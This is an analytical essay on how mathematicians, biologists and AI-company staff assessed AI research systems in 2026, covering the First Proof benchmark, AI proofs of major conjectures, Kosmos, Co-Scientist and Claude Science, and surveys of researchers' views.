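On 12 February 2026 Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity, replied to a student who feared that models would soon make researchers useless. In *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians*, Fortnow (2026) likened AI to "an early career graduate student" and said it was good at searching the literature, drafting papers and turning proofs into a form that a computer can check. He wrote that a few months earlier he would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem, but that this was no longer true. A commenter pointed out that Fortnow was a co-author of a Google paper that reported one such proof.

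Fortnow's rating is close to the one Tao gave o1 about seventeen months earlier, even though models had since gone from failing at research problems to proving small new theorems. The two ratings alone don't reflect that improvement.

The *New York Times* had asked Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, about what seems to be the same student's letter. Hairer replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. His claim was harder to refute than Fortnow's old one, because anyone can point to a new theorem, but experts may disagree about whether its proof contains a new idea. Fortnow did not dispute Hairer's claim but warned that the state of the art could change quickly.

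### First Proof

Hairer was also one of eleven mathematicians who set AI a public test that month. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but had never shared the questions, and they kept the answers encrypted while companies and the public worked on the questions for a week. Unlike the physicists who later built TheoPhysEval, they wanted whole proofs, which only an expert can grade.

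OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten solutions had "a high chance of being correct", but Scientific American reported that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said it was no longer confident in its solution to problem 2 but stood by five others. If those were the other five of the original six, its experts had misjudged roughly one proof in six.

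The main dispute was about how much help the models had received. First Proof barred people from contributing mathematical ideas or hints, but nobody enforced the rules. OpenAI said its models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and several other submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked Scientific American how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved. Schwartz's physics paper raises the same difficulty, but he described his own contribution in detail.

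A second dispute was about novelty. Some of the problems were close to results that mathematicians had already proved, so a model could have adapted an existing proof instead of finding a new one. Because there were only ten problems, excluding even one for this reason removes a tenth of the evidence.

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the models collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. Some of the proofs were nearly impossible to vet. The organisers had no funding and no formal grading, so mathematicians could only discuss the solutions on a message board. One mathematician said the correct solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", which fits Hairer's view that models recombine what people already know.

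The organisers fixed most of these problems in a second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round as an informal experiment and the second, which ran from March to June, as a benchmark. Four AI systems attempted ten new problems on their own. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians refereed the solutions as they would journal submissions, without knowing which system had written them. They could rate a proof as essentially flawless or publishable with minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it.

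The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. This was better than the February result, a total of six that combined everybody's successes and included human help. But ten problems are too few to rank the better systems with any confidence, since a system that got six right could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

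*Nature* wrote that the models did not match the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. That comparison is unfair to the models, because each human solution came from someone who had chosen the problem and worked in that area, and no single mathematician attempted all ten. OpenAI had said of the February problems that a whole academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in a week, which suggests that one person would have done much worse.

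### The proofs of May to November 2026

Three weeks before those results appeared, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

AI did this in May and then failed three or four of First Proof's ordinary research problems in June. Selection explains part of the difference, because a company can try many open problems and announce only those it solves, whereas First Proof also counted the failures. First Proof was therefore better evidence of what to expect on a given problem, although the announcement was good evidence of what the best models could sometimes do.

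By August, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, considered it undeniable that AI could make significant contributions to solving mathematical problems (Barak, 2026, *Math after AI*). He thought solving open problems was a straightforward way to convince sceptics, because a solution is easy to recognise as new and interesting, but he did not think it should be AI's main use in mathematics. He shared both the excitement and the grief of his colleagues.

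On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize offered by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician working on a rival proof, called the announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that the announcement also started a debate over who deserved the credit.

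*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), written that week, shows that a mathematician can rate AI's ability and usefulness highly without welcoming everything it achieves. Matt Baker thought machines were now better than humans at mathematical research in nearly all respects and would soon be at least as creative as anyone alive. He called AI "a fantastic tool" that had helped him prove new theorems, write software and understand ideas. But the solution of a Millennium problem felt to him like "an indescribable loss". He was angry that OpenAI might have acted unethically towards the rival team, though he did not take sides on the facts. He was also angry that news reports left out people who had contributed key ideas.

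Baker also wrote that he had dozens of problems in his notebooks that publicly available models could not solve. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof and used internal models that outsiders could not try. A mathematician with an ordinary subscription might therefore never have seen a model perform at that level, and could still honestly report that "AI can't do my problems" after news of the proof.

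On 5 October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that models could produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They dated this ability to 2026. OpenAI released 706 further results the next day.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a number near x has roughly a 1/ln x chance of being one. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to n:

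π(n) ≈ ∫₂ⁿ dx / ln x

Here π(n) is the number of primes up to n. Under the hypothesis, the error in this estimate is at most about √n, ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly. An equivalent version concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs for which it equals 0. Apart from some that mathematicians already understand, they should all lie on the vertical line where the real part of the input is 1/2.

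AI first proved a weaker version, in which the zeros lie no more than 3/8 from that line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The weaker version limits the error to about n^(1/2 + 3/8), or n^(7/8). Up to n = 10²⁴, where there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes, this allows an error of around 10²¹, about a billion times the 10¹² that the full hypothesis allows.

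On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day several checking programs had confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and proved it without exploiting a loophole in the software.

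Aaronson's reaction shows how much his expectations had changed since 2025. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls a dinner the night before the announcement, when somebody asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He told them not to be sure of such things any more. He bet that the proof would stand, because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had.

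Aaronson's observation also helps to judge Tao's 2023 forecast, which The Decoder considers accurate. By late 2026 models were contributing as much as a co-author, though whether they were trustworthy depended on the form of the result. Mathematicians could rely on a proof in Lean because they trusted the program that checked it, but after First Proof they had good reason to referee a proof in ordinary prose. So Tao was right about what people could do with AI by 2026, but much of their trust was in software other than the language models.

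### Forecasts and doubts that the proofs overtook

| Claim | Made by | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has yet to prove a new theorem | Fortnow, by his own account, in late 2025 | Overtaken by February 2026 |
| No model has had a genuinely new idea | Hairer, February 2026 | Disputed, and hard to settle |
| The Riemann hypothesis may hold out until about 2050 | Tao, October 2026 | Overtaken within weeks |
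| Solving a problem too early can harm mathematics | Tao, September 2026 | Not affected by new proofs |
| A proof must give people understanding | De Toffoli and Duede | Not affected by new proofs |

Tao's estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was the furthest off. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article, says he speculated in an interview that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050. They did solve it together, but about 24 years earlier than he guessed. Others did no better. In a survey that Williams cites, experienced forecasters put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. After an earlier result from Claude, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than the week before.

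Tao may have misjudged the difficulty of the problem as much as the ability of the models. Alessandro Masullo, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis for almost twelve years, wrote a rival 900-page draft proof without AI. He showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still checking it. If it is correct, someone would have proved the hypothesis in 2026 even without AI.

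Hairer's claim about new ideas is harder to assess. By September, Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, had contradicted it in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), writing that the systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas", well beyond calculations or arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. Baker also thought the evidence pointed decisively against anything uniquely human in mathematical creativity. Sahai and Baker had both used newer models than were available to Hairer in February, so all three may have accurately reported what they saw.

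The Riemann proof is an inconclusive test of Hairer's claim. In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" it needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains something genuinely new, but that might have come from Alpöge, who wrote only that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more at the start. If Tao was wrong, Claude might have succeeded by combining known methods on a scale that no person could manage, and Hairer's claim could still hold.

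Nobody can decide between these possibilities until people understand the proof. The weaker result from October is a better test for now because experts have already worked through it.

### Objections about understanding and value

Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

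Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who study the philosophy of mathematics, conclude in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have little to celebrate. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. By this standard, 17 million correct lines that nobody has read are not a proof. They point out that published human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, yet mathematicians accept them because the proofs convey the idea.

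More such results would not weaken this argument, because it is about what counts as a proof, not what models can do. A readable explanation of a particular proof would weaken it in that case. DeepTech reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun writing one for the Riemann proof, although Aaronson expects a full understanding to take years. Barak is confident that people will keep up, because they have always invented abstractions that make difficult results easier. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics even though they have the same kind of brain as their cave-dwelling ancestors.

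There is also a good reason to value a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians have published hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and Yates notes that the proof confirms these results, which depend only on the hypothesis being true. The benefit is smaller than it sounds, though, because nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis.

Tao objects to how companies use AI, and he has never denied that it is powerful. Baker quotes him as arguing that mathematicians pose most problems because trying to solve them develops the field, and that the answer itself is often of little interest. People try a method, see why it fails and invent a better one, and others study even a partial solution for ideas. If AI supplies the answer first and its developers reveal little about how it got there, much of this work may never happen. Tao thought the result could then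 be "a net negative" for mathematics.

The argument depends on whether people stop working on a problem once they know the answer. The Waterloo project shows that they don't always stop, but a young researcher gets little credit for a second proof, so the incentive to keep working on it weakens.

In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, Tao proposed changing those incentives. McBurnett quotes him as saying that the profession should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", meaning explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs, and finding the right proof to replace the first one. In September he and more than 20 other Fields medallists signed a declaration warning companies not to treat open problems as mere benchmarks, and over 7,200 mathematicians added their names within days. The next month, in *Math 2.0* (Tao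 2026), he blamed the state of mathematics on "excessive emphasis" on solving open problems automatically. He still used AI himself, and the same post links to a summary of his views that an AI maintains.

Others have made similar proposals. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues that proofs were always a stand-in for understanding and lose that role when a machine can produce them without understanding. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he wants universities to reward a "motivated explanation" as they have rewarded new proofs. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, predicted that the results in OpenAI's collection would turn out to be true. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), she wrote that the threat was losing the "human infrastructure" for understanding mathematics, the people and institutions that sustain it.

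Some mathematicians welcome the change. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the Riemann proof a good omen and said mathematics had entered a new era. He expects machines to supply answers first and people to then work out the reasons and choose the next questions.

### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Most of these opinions come from established researchers whose jobs are fairly safe. Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed people whose jobs are not, and published the results on 29 October 2026. They had 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* give the main figures:

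| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a permanent academic job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70% in the first row includes every young mathematician who reported being less likely to stay, whether their chance of staying had fallen from 90% to 85% or they had almost given up. It is not the share who plan to leave. In answer to a separate question, 81% said they had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so.

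Respondents used AI despite disliking it. Among those who described their use, 85% searched the literature with AI, 68% looked for mistakes, 54% had it prove specific results and 13% had generated complete proofs. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of those who used AI in research paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or some 46 people, spent $200 a month of a student's or postdoc's income on OpenAI's top subscription. The usual motive was fear of falling behind in the race to publish, which many of *Nature*'s respondents also described.

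The answers probably overstate the gloom among young mathematicians. The questionnaire was first meant to gather opinions within MIT's mathematics department for a letter about the problems AI was causing, and then spread to other universities. Worried people had more reason to fill it in and pass it on. The three students say that the sample was voluntary and not representative. Only a very lopsided sample of a contented profession would produce more than seven unfavourable answers about motivation for every favourable one, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

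Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, so the survey captures the reaction to the Navier–Stokes announcement but not to OpenAI's 706 results or the Riemann proof. Opinion may well have become gloomier since, and some people may have adjusted, but only repeating the survey would show whether either has happened. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, began collecting further responses later that month. His *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) asks about respondents' position in the profession as well as their views, but he says it is not a rigorous survey.

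The free-text answers describe a change in how mathematicians treat each other. One group told a visitor about a problem it had spent months on, and everyone agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete AI-written proof. Some respondents had stopped discussing unfinished work or listing future directions at the end of their papers, much as Karch and other physicists have become more careful about sharing ideas. Others said that their supervisors answered questions by telling them to ask the AI, or that professors sent them AI-written proofs to check.

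The survey also asked about the future that Tao and other senior mathematicians propose, in which mathematicians digest proofs produced by machines. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than spend their careers this way, even though their reasons for choosing mathematics seemed to suit such work. Most had wanted to understand a subject deeply or to create and enjoy something beautiful, and solving problems came only third. Some doubted that any funder would pay large numbers of young people to explain finished proofs, and they expected AI to take over that job too.

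## Biologists' assessments of AI research systems

Lisa Hui, a professor of obstetrics at the University of Melbourne, said in 2026 that using an AI research system was like working with "a very fast, very well-read research assistant". Her team thought the system's main finding was speculative. Biologists often have to leave such questions open because testing an idea in a laboratory can take months. In tests of Google's Co-Scientist published that year, six of eleven ideas for drugs worked on cells in a dish. However, experts had chosen which ideas to test, and only three of the eleven had a human comparison.

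### How Kosmos works

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, released Kosmos on 5 November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad goal, such as explaining why certain neurons are vulnerable to ageing. As Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues describe in *Kosmos* (2025), the system then works in cycles for up to twelve hours:

1. Some agents analyse the data by writing code while others search the literature, with up to ten tasks in each cycle.
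2. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a shared record, called a world model, which keeps a long run from losing its thread.
3. It uses that record to choose the tasks for the next cycle.
4. When it judges the goal complete, it writes up three or four discoveries, linking each statement to the code or paper behind it.

An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers.

Kosmos can't do experiments, so it depends on data that people have collected. In one project, researchers had cooled mice by activating certain neurons, which protected the animals' brains from injury. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from 17 mice and concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The researchers had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it.

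Edison presented seven discoveries. Three repeated human findings, and four were new. The team checked the new ones by computer, mostly against other data, and laboratory tests were still under way at launch.

### Why "six months of work" is a weak unit

Seven scientists who had tried Kosmos estimated that the findings of one 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. With so few people, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 3.8 to 8.4 months. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, called human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and offered two checks. The three findings that people had already made had taken them about four months each. Edison also counted the tasks in a run, allowing 15 minutes per paper, two hours per analysis and 174 working hours per month:

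(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

The second check assumes that a person would have done everything Kosmos did. A biologist who knows her field wouldn't read 1,500 papers to interpret one dataset. If she read 150 and skipped half the analyses as unpromising, the same formula would give 1.2 months.

It is also unclear whether the scientists were estimating calendar months or months of full-time work. Edison asked how much calendar time their laboratory would need and, separately, how many full-time staff would work on the project. Six calendar months could mean one person working full-time or a busy clinician working a few hours a week.

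The estimate also starts when the data arrive, so it leaves out the experiments, which Kosmos can't speed up.

Most importantly, months measure effort, and a dead end can take as much effort as a discovery. Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos often chases results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, so they often run it several times on the same question. They also report that the estimated months rose in a straight line with the length of the run. But the estimates only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, and a straight line through those points is roughly

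months = 2 + 0.2 × cycles.

Extending the line to zero cycles would make a run with no cycles worth two months. Either the line doesn't hold for short runs, or people give generous credit to any report that looks like it took a lot of work.

FutureHouse says on its website, without mentioning these doubts, that its AI scientist accomplishes in one day what human scientists accomplish in six months.

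### Which of Kosmos's statements were wrong

To measure accuracy, Edison gave scientists 102 statements from three reports. The scientists couldn't use the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They repeated the data analyses and looked for support in the literature. For interpretations, they were to assume the results were correct and judge whether the conclusion reasonably followed. The counts in this table are those that match the percentages Mitchener and colleagues published.

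| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The scientists judged only 19 interpretations, so the true share that are right could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but interpretation was probably the weakest area. It may be even weaker in practice than the table shows, because the scientists ignored any errors in the underlying results when they judged the interpretations. If an interpretation depends on one data analysis, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about half.

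Kosmos misinterpreted one result about fats in the membranes of brain cells. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of these fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice the researchers kept warm. Kosmos concluded that this shift could help preserve the membranes in the cold. The evaluator doubted that such a small difference mattered, especially since untreated mice fell between the two groups. Kosmos reported the numbers correctly but overstated their importance, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to make excessively strong claims.

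A typical report contains 75 to 100 claims, so at the measured error rate, 15 to 21 of them would be wrong. An expert has to find those errors and then decide which of the correct claims are worth pursuing. At an hour per claim, this review would take about two weeks of full-time work.

Outside researchers also found mixed results. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation by checking whether randomly chosen genes did as well. Kosmos had proposed that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched it. A second gene in the same hypothesis failed the test, and a 12-gene predictor of prostate cancer recurrence gave an ambiguous result.

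The remaining hypothesis linked cells' capacity to respond to DNA damage to their reaction to radiation. About 76% of random gene sets performed equally well, and Nusrat and Nusrat called the hypothesis false. "Unsupported" would be fairer, because the data covered only four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in twelve.

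Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that such a system could become a "junior collaborator" whose work someone else verifies. Their verification used the same data as Kosmos, so even the CDO1 result still needs to be tested on new cells.

### The Melbourne study of amniotic fluid

In 2026 Melbourne Medical School gave three teams an "AI co-scientist" that could work on a problem for up to twelve hours. Keenan describes the results in *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* but does not name the product or its version. The school wanted an honest assessment and had no product of its own to sell.

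Hui's team gave the system a published dataset that the team knew well. The dataset covers the proteins in tiny packages that fetal tissues shed into amniotic fluid, and the mix of these proteins changes during pregnancy. The system's main finding was that cells sort different proteins into the packages as the fetus develops.

The team objected that the claim was based on a small number of samples with limited statistical support, and that there was a simpler explanation. Different tissues may contribute different shares of the packages as pregnancy advances, which would change the overall mix even if each cell's packages stayed the same. Both explanations fit a change in the mixed fluid, so analyzing the same data further might not show which is right. One way to tell them apart would be to collect packages from a single type of fetal cell at several stages and see whether their contents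 change.

Hui's comparison of the system to a research assistant reflects its strengths. The system quickly linked her data to animal studies, tissue atlases and protein databases, a task that would otherwise have taken weeks. It also identified possible biomarkers that the team had not prioritised and suggested a new line of research. Hui valued it for suggesting new questions rather than for giving answers, and it could do that without being a reliable judge of which ideas are true.

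The other two teams found faults they could detect without an experiment. One, which was studying childhood disadvantage, got through weeks of preliminary work in hours but sometimes found the volume of output overwhelming. The other asked for lists of genes involved in cancer and found that many of the references led to unrelated papers. The system also misapplied some of the rules that specialists use to judge whether a mutation matters to a patient. Keenan considers the almost-right outputs the most dangerous, because only an expert would think to question them.

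### Early users of Claude Science

Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, connects Claude to scientific databases and has a separate agent check citations and calculations. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) reports large time savings by two early users. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, completed some analyses in about a tenth of the usual time, and his group independently validated the results. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, had previously needed up to two years to write one long literature review and now had about ten such reviews.

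Mackenzie also interviewed Francis and Lecoq, along with Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, an article in *The Scientist*. Anthropic had given Francis and Lecoq early access, so neither was fully independent of the company. The praise and most of the criticism come from the same people, and the two accounts differ mainly in what they include.

Lecoq told Mackenzie that researchers had to check the reviews carefully because they contained occasional mistakes, and that Claude couldn't read paywalled papers. He also found it weak at judging the quality of a study, as opposed to counting the studies that support an idea. He said that scientists have to learn to doubt, whereas developers train models to predict the next piece of text. His ten reviews are therefore hard to compare with one that took two years. According to Anthropic, his team was still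 working with experts to improve the agents that check the reviews.

Francis said that Claude often suggested the same three next steps he had in mind and added a couple he hadn't thought of. This is good evidence that Claude can propose sensible analyses, but it doesn't show that the extra ideas are right, and Francis said some of them led nowhere. Claude also refused some of his team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of safeguards against biological weapons.

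Lau found the tool more transparent than ordinary Claude but worried that lab heads short of money might use AI instead of hiring young scientists. All three planned to keep using it.

None of these accounts includes a laboratory test of an idea from Claude Science. Manifold Bio, which designs medicines to reach particular tissues, used Claude Science to choose targets for its latest experiments, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the results.

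### AI hypotheses tested in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI-generated hypotheses hold up in experiments comes from Google's Co-Scientist, which is built on Gemini. Its agents propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of some of its suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia and liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Most were existing drugs that doctors might use for a new purpose. An earlier test used GPT-4 to suggest drug combinations for breast cancer, according to the 2026 review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*.

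| Test | AI ideas that worked | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs chosen with expert guidance | 3 of 5 | No drugs chosen without AI |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs proposed without expert input | 1 of 3 | No drugs chosen without AI |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 chosen by a human expert |
| GPT-4, breast cancer combinations, first round | 3 of 12 | Combinations already known to work |
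| GPT-4, breast cancer combinations, second round | 3 of 4 | None given |

The liver fibrosis test is the only one that compared an AI system's choices with a human expert's. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates based on his own reading and expertise, while Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's candidates reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue, and neither of Peltz's did.

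This comparison is encouraging but far too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. Two of the five candidates succeeded, and both were among Co-Scientist's three. If Co-Scientist and Peltz were equally good at choosing, this would happen 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs of candidates consist only of Co-Scientist's choices.

Peltz's picks may also not have been his best guesses. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* says he chose them because they had more published support. Two earlier studies had looked at one of the AI's drugs, vorinostat, for liver fibrosis, so the AI's success was not entirely new.

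In the leukaemia tests, KIRA6 was the one success among the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed without expert input, but its results varied by cell type. It inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar and non-leukaemia cells at 180 nanomolar, so there may be a dose that harms the cancer and spares the non-leukaemia cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that killed them would probably also harm the non-leukaemia cells.

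Many drugs that harm cells in a dish never help a patient. Nobody can tell how much better than chance three out of five is without a comparison group of drugs drawn at random from the same list.

Experts also decided what to test. Oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked leukaemia candidates, so the hit rate reflects their judgement as well as the system's ranking. With another system, described in *Hakken* (2026), experts chose only three of almost 3,000 prioritised hypotheses for laboratory tests. Testing so few helps explain the backlog of untested hypotheses that scientists told Google about.

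The alternative is to ask experts to rate untested ideas, as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does on a large scale. But Si and colleagues showed that such ratings can change substantially once somebody tries the idea.

Co-Scientist had a higher hit rate than GPT-4 had in its first round, but this does not establish that newer models have better ideas. GPT-4's combinations had to beat ones that already worked, whereas Co-Scientist's drugs only had to inhibit cells. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) adds that the hypotheses were largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". It is also easier to test whether a drug slows cancer cells than to test a new explanation of how cells sort proteins.

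José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top-ranked answer was that these pieces of DNA acquire tails from different viruses, which his team had spent most of a decade working out but had not published. The match is impressive, but the two periods are not comparable, because Penadés's team had also done the experiments that showed the idea was true. Without those experiments, nobody would have known which of Co-Scientist's five answers to believe.

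### Models, tasks or the delay before an answer

Schwartz, a physicist, rated a model at the level of a second-year graduate student, whereas the biologists compared theirs with a research assistant or a junior collaborator. Rodriques and Hinks likened Kosmos to a "reagent kit" that a laboratory uses on important problems when it needs to. This difference between the fields has exceptions. Edison equated a Kosmos run with months of a doctoral or postdoctoral scientist's time, and physicists such as Maldacena described what AI did for them without naming a career stage.

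Differences between the models are unlikely to be the main reason. Edison released Kosmos less than two months before Schwartz finished his project, and Claude Science uses the same family of models that he used.

The tasks better explain why biologists tend to name the part of the job an AI system can do instead of ranking it as a student. Schwartz gave Claude a complete student project that could be done entirely on a computer. A biology student also has to grow cells, handle animals and work out why an experiment failed, so a system that does none of this is hard to compare with a student. *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (Buntz, 2026) cites a poll of 300 industry leaders that shows the same division, with 54% seeing AI deliver value in regulatory documents and 1% in laboratory experiments.

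The wording of the questions also affects the assessments. Edison's users gave a length of time because Edison asked for one, while Schwartz chose his own scale.

Biologists hesitate over the most interesting ideas because it takes a long time to find out whether they are right. Schwartz could show within two weeks that Claude's central formula was wrong, whereas Hui could only call the sorting mechanism speculative. This delay does not explain the complaints about false references, overstated conclusions and tiny samples, because experts could find those faults by reading the work.

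The wait for laboratory results also means that biologists' assessments of AI systems are out of date by the time they are published. Gottweis and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, but the research goals in their main computer evaluation dated from February 2025 or earlier. Automated laboratories can shorten the wait, although Google DeepMind points out that cells still need time to grow.

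Biologists can be as definite as physicists when experimental results come quickly. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to an automated laboratory that made a protein without living cells. Scientific American reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. "Honestly, it's a pretty big deal," Jewett said.

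## How staff at AI companies rate AI's help with their own research

In late 2025 Anthropic asked some of its staff how much Claude Opus 4.5 had raised their productivity. The median answer was 100%, or twice as much work done, and it was the same when Anthropic asked about Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. Researchers at AI companies are rating products that their employers sell. They also use new models before anyone else, and they seldom face the long waits that biologists do because they run most of their experiments on computers.

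### Anthropic's staff study of August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) reports that they used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive on average. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%. The best models available to them during the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

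The two- to threefold increase that Anthropic describes is in the productivity gain from AI, which rose from 20% to 50%. An engineer who would produce 100 units of work without AI would have gone from 120 units with it to 150, a 25% increase in output over the year before.

The 2024 figures come from the same people's memories, not from an earlier survey. People used to a better model may remember the old one as less helpful than it seemed at the time, which would exaggerate the improvement.

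Anthropic's usage records are firmer evidence of change than its staff's own ratings. The company compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts about designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Staff were handing over longer and harder jobs, although the transcripts don't show how valuable the results were.

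Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as interactive charts, small tools and exploratory experiments, was extra work that nobody would have done by hand. If the percentages refer to output, this work made up about 16% (0.59 × 0.27) of everything they produced. That is 24 of the engineer's 150 units, or nearly half of the 50 units she gained from AI. Such work may add little value, as METR's survey of technical workers suggested.

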